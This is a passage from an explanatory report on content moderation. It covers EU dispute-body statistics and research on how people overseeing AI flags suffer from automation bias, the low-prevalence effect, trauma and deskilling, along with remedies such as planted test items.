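But the 1,433 cases are far from a random sample of posts, or even of reports. Someone had to notice the post, report it, disagree with the result, know that the centre existed and fill in a form. The centre has called dispute bodies "Europe's best-kept-secret", according to Dawn. Three campaign groups supplied more than 1,000 of the cases the centre reviewed about posts left online. All three focus on hate speech, so they probably account for most of the 1,433.

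Like YouTube's reversal rates, the 70% doesn't measure how often platforms make mistakes. If platforms had wrongly left up just 1% of a million reported posts, there would have been 10,000 mistakes, and campaigners could still have found 1,006 to dispute.

The campaign groups don't seem to have raised the rate, though. The centre disagreed with platforms in 68% of the groups' cases. If exactly 1,000 of the 1,433 came from the groups, the rate for the rest would be about 75%. Individuals and other organisations evidently chose their cases at least as selectively.

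The same caution applies to comparisons between platforms. Davies wrote in *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes* that TikTok fared worst, with the centre rejecting 83% of TikTok's decisions to leave up reported hate speech, compared with 58% of YouTube's. TikTok may be worse, but the gap could also reflect which groups brought the disputes. The centre disagreed with platforms in 84% of the cases from digiQ, a Slovak group, and 64% of those from the Polish association NEVER AGAIN, so a platform with more of digiQ's cases would tend to look worse.

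The disputes are better evidence of which kinds of post the platforms miss. Most of digiQ's cases involved hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or the platforms hadn't assessed at all. This fits the complaints from Meta staff about languages other than English. Platforms also remove posts wrongly. The centre disagreed with 65 of 100 removals under rules on restricted goods, such as drugs and weapons, but with none of 19 decisions to leave such posts up.

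These mistakes are harder to correct than to find. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' cases and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. Suspended users have even less chance of a real review. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. The centre says platforms sometimes claim they can't find the content, or send only the text of the user's profile. When a platform doesn't supply the content, the user wins by default, but no outsider has examined the suspension and the platform doesn't have to lift it.

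During the period covered by the centre's first report, which ran to August 2025, YouTube refused to send the centre any content, so most disputes about YouTube went undecided. A YouTube spokesperson told Courthouse News that the centre "has not put in place the privacy safeguards necessary" for sharing user data. YouTube wouldn't provide any without an agreement that complied with the GDPR.

The privacy concern was reasonable, because a disputed video can contain personal data about its uploader and other people. But Meta and TikTok had managed to share some content, and YouTube has since signed an agreement and sent its first items, so the obstacle wasn't permanent. In the meantime, the refusal mainly hurt people whose videos YouTube had removed, because the centre can open a link to a post that is still online and judge it without the platform's help. It reviewed 227 such YouTube cases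 in the year to March 2026, but its breakdown of nearly 600 reviewed removals lists only Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. YouTube still maintains that the DSA doesn't cover comments, which would leave people who report abuse in comments with no outside body to turn to.

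## How well people review what machines flag

European law relies on competent people to catch software's mistakes. Experiments have measured how often people catch them, mostly by testing radiologists, because researchers can use scans from patients with a confirmed diagnosis. Platforms publish far less about their moderators, so conclusions about moderators rest largely on evidence from hospitals and psychology laboratories.

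### Following a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

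| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, so a hospital couldn't tell from those cases who would catch an error. When the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced readers gave the correct rating less than half the time.

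These effects are probably larger than hospitals would see. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the researchers simulated the system and that its error rate was high. The experiment also compared different mammograms, so part of the gap could be due to some being harder to read than others.

In a study published in July 2026, ten readers interpreted the same 60 mammography cases twice, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. When the tool failed to mark a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they also examined those images slightly less.

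However, when the tool wrongly marked a healthy breast, readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases, compared with 21% when they read alone. The tool gave each mark a score, and a low score may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram with marks scored at 10% and 35%, six readers raised a false alarm without the tool and two did with it.

False alarms can mislead inexperienced reviewers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, some of which the software had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable when the marks were hidden and 23% when they were shown. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases.

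One possible reason for the difference is that an expert can inspect and reject a false mark but has no reason to look again when a mark is missing. A moderator working through a review queue is in the safer position because every item there is flagged. The risk is greater for items that software has labelled harmless and a person only glances at, such as the mammograms tagged as normal in the German screening study.

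### A person and a model judging the same case

People can also give software too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays, with or without an AI prediction and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Those who saw its predictions moved their estimates toward them, but became no more accurate on average and took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their accuracy.

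Predictions helped when the AI was confident that a patient didn't have the condition and did harm when it was uncertain, so the average concealed both effects. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which is the reverse of automation bias, and they treated those predictions as independent evidence even though they came from the same X-ray the radiologists were reading.

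Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. A shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by six, making them 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. The AI detects the same shadow and also predicts 40%. Its prediction adds no new information, so the probability is still 40%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence counts the shadow twice and gets odds of 36 to 9, or 80%.

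This is a problem for tiered oversight, because thresholds send people the items with middling scores, and seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists worse at judging such cases. An organisation might do better to hide those scores from its reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, either a radiologist or the AI should decide most cases alone. Their study has the same weakness as LinkedIn's tests, though, since the answers it treated as correct came from the combined judgment of five other radiologists.

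Many other experiments have found similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* To compare different tasks, they expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores typically vary. People with AI help scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

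The result depended on which was better. If people were, the combination beat both by 0.46. If the AI was, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One experiment in the analysis shows both patterns, with the same software accuracy in each task:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

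Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If they are right, sending doubtful items to people improves decisions only when people are better than the software at those items.

Generative AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. A newer analysis by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, draws 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI help scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents selected and analysed the papers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 at each stage.

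*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors who used an LLM had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those who didn't. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, LLM suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and the improvement was much smaller when the suggestions were biased.

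People may get better results if they can learn when to trust the software. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case. Among experiments in which the AI explained its advice, people and AI together scored 0.30 above the better of the two alone with such feedback, and 0.31 below without it. The 0.30 estimate is uncertain, and no experiment directly compared feedback with no feedback. But the finding could help explain why explanations did so little for the fraud analysts, who were working on past payments.

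### When violations are rare

Reviewers also tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when its base rate is low, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

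Experts also miss more when what they're looking for is rare, even in their normal work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a US hospital's screening work over nine months. About 1% of the scans in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 added scans in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers.

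Seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work were found by all six radiologists in the later session, so the cause can't simply be that the cancers were hard to see. The two settings differed in more than the base rate, but the researchers argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real. False alarms were less common in daily work (20% compared with 27%), though that difference could be chance.

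Reviewers could miss more targets because they have become worse at telling them from harmless items, or because they now want more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large change in how much evidence people wanted, but no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from harmless items. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average effect may be too high.

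Boredom may contribute as well. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. A break might therefore restore a reviewer's attention without changing how often they expect to find a violation.

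Automatic removal could cause this effect by making violations rarer in the review queue. On the hypothetical platform described earlier, removing the highest-scored posts cuts violations from 31% of the queue to 13.6%. If that raised reviewers' miss rate from 12% to 20%, they would leave up about 1,250 more of the queue's 15,600 violations each day. These miss rates are illustrative, since the experiments didn't test moderators.

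The effect could even be the opposite. Most of the evidence comes from people searching for an object in an image, but a moderator often has to decide whether something in plain view counts as a violation. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments closer to this second task, in which people sorted items that varied by degree. When one category became rarer, people who got no feedback widened it to include milder cases, while those who got feedback after every item became more reluctant to use it.

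A moderator who rarely learns the outcome of a decision might therefore start removing milder insults as serious ones disappear from the queue. A platform could test for this by planting the same posts in queues with different shares of violations, much as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms.

### Seconds per decision

A moderator in London described a workload of 1,200 videos a day, which would leave 21 seconds for each in a seven-hour shift. Moderators of reader comments at The New York Times had about 32 seconds for each comment in 2016. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues took an average of 2.8 minutes per patient, but their treatment decisions still matched the reference standard only 73% of the time.

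In a 2018 post about how Facebook enforces its rules, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that its review teams made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases, depending on the type of content. If two reviewers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they will disagree on 18% of posts.

Errors at that rate also distort the results of appeals. Suppose users appeal 1,000 correct removals, and a second reviewer who is right 90% of the time decides each case. The reviewer will wrongly restore about 100 posts, producing a reversal rate of 10%. Experienced reviewers working slowly would make fewer of these errors, which is a reason to give appeals more time than the original decisions got.

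Reviewing the same claims repeatedly can bias moderators toward believing them too. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, professional moderators rated headlines they had seen before as more accurate than new ones, whether the headlines were true or false. Moderators are especially exposed to this effect because false claims keep returning to their queues.

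### Distressing material and blurred images

RMIT reports that doctors diagnosed 140 former moderators at one consultancy with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. It doesn't give the total number of staff, so the figure doesn't show how common the disorder is among moderators. At another consultancy, some workers became addicted to graphic content, and others moved towards extreme views after reading misinformation and hate speech every day.

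Moderators can't protect themselves from disturbing material by scrolling past it, as other users can. One former Facebook moderator described having to watch a video to the end to find exactly where it broke a rule. *Trauma behind the algorithm* adds that moderators have to think about nuance and cultural meaning, which makes it harder to watch the material without taking it in.

Meta lets reviewers blur images or view them in greyscale, and the evidence for these tools is mixed. *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) evaluated both in live review work. Greyscale reduced the emotional impact, but reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020), people could uncover parts of a blurred image as needed, which reduced the emotional impact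 with no loss of speed or accuracy.

RMIT notes that a recent Australian study casts doubt on whether either technique works. Neither can help much with violence that a moderator must see clearly to judge, or with sound and text.

### Losing skill

People who rely on software may also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths.

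The study covered only colonoscopies done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The plausible range for the fall was wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study's design leaves other explanations open. The study was not randomized, so patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. The centres also did 74% more procedures in the second period (1,382 in total, 734 of them with AI), so doctors may have had less time to look. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures, though it may be long enough to get used to waiting for the software's highlight.

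Moderators may face this risk in a different form, because they still practise every day but only on the cases that software leaves them. If the software removes nearly all graphic violence, for example, a new moderator may see too few cases to learn the rule well, and the platform would discover this only when the software failed or the rule changed.

### What has helped

Few of the remedies that organisations might try have good evidence behind them, and some that sound sensible have failed in tests.

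When people judge a case before seeing the software's answer, it can't influence their first impression. In the German screening study, safety-net warnings shown after radiologists had made their own assessment helped them find cancers, but the study didn't compare these with warnings shown earlier. Agarwal and colleagues had 35 radiologists diagnose each patient without the AI before doing so with it, and found no evidence that the order affected the quality of their diagnoses. Judging first may help people notice what the software missed, but it doesn't help them combine the software's judgment with their own.

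Planted test items have a clearer benefit. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, they mixed 50 extra trials with a target into 150 ordinary ones, and told participants after each extra trial where the target was. Detection in the ordinary trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. The ordinary trials contained 30 targets, so it took 50 planted items to find about two more.

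The benefit was also narrow, because planting items with only one of the two letters that people were looking for didn't improve detection of the other. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes that resembled the planted target, which may explain this. Planting obvious threats in a moderator's queue might therefore not help the moderator spot coded drug adverts.

Planted items also let the organisation measure what each reviewer misses, because it knows the right answers. Airports already project images of fake weapons into passengers' bags to train and monitor screeners. Evans and colleagues suggest a similar audit for radiology, and none of their radiologists reported recognising a planted scan during normal work.

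Becker and colleagues describe conflicting results on whether double reading reduces the low-prevalence effect. If two readers each miss 30% of violations independently, both will miss only 9%. But two people who see the same long run of harmless items can both become reluctant to report anything, so their misses may not be independent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases were no better than a second reader at raising sensitivity. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists used second readers only for the highest-scored scans and still found more cancers, which suggests using second readers selectively.

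Wolfe and colleagues tried several changes to the search task, including paired searchers and forced slower answers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved the detection of rare targets was a burst of trials with many targets and feedback. It also produced more false alarms. A platform could imitate it by returning some near-certain violations to the review queue, which would also audit automatic removals. If the hypothetical platform returned 5,000 of its highest-scored posts, violations would rise from 13.6% to about 17% of the queue, and reviewing the added posts would take 12 reviewers a day. But many of those posts would be near-copies of known material, so the benefit might be narrow, as it was with planted letters.

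Berger and colleagues link feedback to better use of AI advice, but Caruso and colleagues link feedback after every item to a stronger low-prevalence effect, because it keeps reminding people that most items are harmless. Giving feedback mainly on planted items, as Becker and colleagues did, may avoid strengthening that effect. For repeated false claims, prompting moderators to think about accuracy is a simpler measure, and it has shown a benefit among working moderators.

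The case for rotating reviewers between tasks is indirect, because none of the experiments described here tested it on working moderators. If wandering attention causes many misses, rotation or breaks should reduce them. Rotation would also limit how long any one person spends on graphic material.

Smaller queues give people more time, but forcing them to slow down didn't work, which suggests that time alone isn't enough. How the queue shrinks probably matters more. Automatic removal shortens the hypothetical platform's queue but makes violations rarer among the remaining posts. Halving the model's false positive rate would shorten the queue more, to 94,750 posts, and make violations more common in it, giving reviewers more reason to expect one in each post.
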